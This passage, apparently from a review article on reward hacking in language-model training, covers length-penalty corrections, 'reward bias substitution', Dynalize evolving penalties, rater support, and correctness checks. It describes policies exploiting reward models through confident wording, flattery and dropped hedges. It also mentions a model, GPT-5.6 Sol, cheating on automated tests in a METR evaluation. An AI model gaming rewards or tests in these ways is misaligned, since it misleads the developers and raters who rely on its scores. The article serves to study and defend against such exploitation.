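|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

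Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Phrases like "I'm not certain, but" add length, so a length penalty discourages them. Other research has found that reward models favour confident answers, so a policy that drops its hedges may both reduce its length penalty and score higher with the reward model. Lamparth's team uses the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards another.

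The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Average confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers did not test whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The experiment shows that the length penalty did unexpected harm, but not exactly how.

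### Why the original test data miss the harm

Lamparth and colleagues use a simple model to show how a correction can pass every test on existing data and still fail in training. Suppose a proxy adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in suitable units, and a designer removes length from the sum. If the three features are normally distributed among the reference policy's answers, the exponential formula gives the resulting changes in the trained policy's averages:

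change in length = −Var(length) / β,

change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β,

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β.

For example, let β and all three variances be 1. If shorter answers tend to be more confident (a covariance of −0.5) and longer ones tend to be better (a covariance of 0.5), removing length raises average confidence by 0.5 and lowers average quality by 0.5.

The variances and covariances in these formulas describe the reference policy's answers. A benchmark contains other answers, in which length may be unrelated to confidence or quality. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies for which a correction looks identical on the benchmark, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. In training, the correction improves quality for two of the policies and lowers it for the other two. In each pair, it also changes a second bias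 for one policy. Lamparth and colleagues call any such change "substitution", even when the second bias decreases.

The proof requires the benchmark's answers to differ from the reference policy's. A developer who tests on the reference policy's own answers and knows β can use the exponential formula to predict what training will do. But the prediction becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the reference policy rarely writes. The researchers therefore recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as the quality.

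They also retested two published corrections for length, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all the answers to a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the best answer is chosen from answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation grew slightly stronger on average, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the correction lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

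The second correction, by Fein and colleagues (2026), removes a pattern linked to length from the reward model's internal activity. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on the general instructions, and improved the answers with four of them. Correcting a single bias can therefore work, but a developer has to examine the answers the corrected model selects.

Published research rarely includes enough of this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases and found none that could rule out substitution. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved but did not report what happened to its other biases.

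### Penalties that change during training

If a policy keeps finding new exploits, designers can look for them while it trains. Baldo and colleagues' method, *Dynalize*, keeps the reward model and subtracts a list of penalties that changes as training goes on:

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of listed behaviours in the answer).

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable behaviours in the answers that training is about to reinforce, and describes each one so that a judge could recognise it in a single answer. The system adds at most one new penalty at a time, and only if the behaviour appears in answers to at least two prompts. A second, smaller language model then checks every answer against the list of penalties. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

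Dynalize found 20 behaviours in counselling, including stacked questions and menus of options, and 15 in creative writing, including drawn-out sentimental endings. With the reward model alone, over 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties added, the average was below two.

Quality also improved on the outside tests. With the penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80 rather than 3.37, and the final writing score was 60.5 rather than 54.8. The reward model's scores were lower with the penalties, as expected if the policy had given up some undeserved reward. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the outside tests, which could have favoured the method, but two other language models rated the counselling conversations and found similar gains.

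Scores still fell slightly from their peaks of 3.92 and 62.1. Part of the decline may be chance, since the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, but the decline makes it unclear whether the method prevents over-optimisation or delays it.

Dynalize can penalise a behaviour only after it has begun to appear, and only if the language model recognises it as a fault. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. A policy might also learn variants of a behaviour that the judge misses, as happened with the filters in Williams and colleagues' booking conversations.

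The penalties could cause substitution. Two of the 20 counselling penalties discourage hedging, and one of these targets remarks like "tell me if this misses the mark". If hedging keeps a model's confidence in line with its knowledge, as Lamparth and colleagues suggest, these penalties could make the counsellor overconfident. None of the five scores in the counselling test specifically measures overconfidence.

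### Helping the raters

Better evidence helps raters notice differences in quality, but it doesn't necessarily change what they like. In the earlier example of a mistaken user, it can lead raters to favor the right answer if their bias is as small as Sharma and colleagues' estimates suggest (b = 0.24). They choose the wrong answer 56% of the time when they notice none of the difference in quality, but only 41% of the time when they notice all of it. With b = 1, they usually choose the wrong answer even when they notice all of it.

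The white lines worked for the robot hand because they gave evaluators the one simple piece of information they lacked. Results on harder tasks have been less encouraging. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators had limited time but could consult the passage or run the code, yet they still accepted many of the trained models' errors. The study didn't vary the time or the access, so it doesn't show how much the evaluators would have benefited from more of either.

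Clearer instructions have limits too. Baldo and colleagues cite Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026), who found that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric.

Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors when a task is near or beyond expert level. A model can write a critique that points out possible flaws, or two models can argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Explanations seem to help, judging by Sharma and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers, but they help less with the hardest misconceptions.

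But a critique is also an attempt to persuade, and a model trained on raters' approval may write one that is convincing without being right. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as closely linked to changes of opinion as true ones. Debate avoids this problem only if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. That is likely when a debater can point to a sentence in the source, and less likely when the dispute depends on specialist knowledge that the judge doesn't have.

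### Replacing judgment with a check

In tasks such as mathematics and coding, a program can check the result, so flattery and confident wording do not increase the reward. In Wen and colleagues' study, rewarding correctness also made the model's remaining errors less misleading.

Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with an environment among the tasks that often lack such checks. These tasks can have several good outcomes, and the best one may depend on the context, people's preferences or long-term consequences. In counselling, for example, a program can check whether a reply contains a question, but not whether it is the right question for that person.

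When no check is available, some methods reward the model's own certainty or agreement among several of its answers. This requires no raters, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would score well on both. Written rubrics are another substitute, but they reward only what their writers thought to include.

A check can also be incomplete, because someone still has to write the solution or the tests, and a policy can exploit whatever they leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation involved automated tests and no human judgment. Checks of correctness therefore remove the biases of raters and reward models, but the proxy can still be flawed.

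### Costs and coverage

| Remedy | Main cost | Reward model's own errors | Bias copied from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Loses some real improvement | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Ensemble | Several models score every answer | Reduces errors the models don't share | No effect if all learned from the same raters |
| Retraining on known exploits | New comparisons and another training run | Reduces the errors found | Helps only if better judges label the data |
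| Correcting one bias | Little computing, but broad testing afterwards | Reduces the named bias | Reduces the named bias |
| Evolving penalties | A language model checks every answer | Reduces what the monitor notices | Reduces what the monitor notices |
| Help for raters | Skilled people's time | Little direct effect | Helps if raters lacked evidence |
| Correctness checks | Someone must write a sound check | Avoids them | Avoids it |

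Biases copied from human raters are harder to remove, because the raters' comparisons contain no sign that anything is wrong. Designers need evidence from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as an expert who has read the document or a test that runs the code. Another language model may share it, since the three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges favoured flattery more than people did.

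Designers automate so much of this work because it would take people too long. Baldo and colleagues' policy wrote about 102,000 replies in one counselling run. At three minutes each, a person would need more than 5,000 hours to check them all. The large model that proposed penalties read only about 1% of the replies, and a smaller model checked the rest against the larger model's list. Experts could review a sample of that size, and they would best spend their time on the current policy's replies that the reward model scores highest, because any exploits will be among them.
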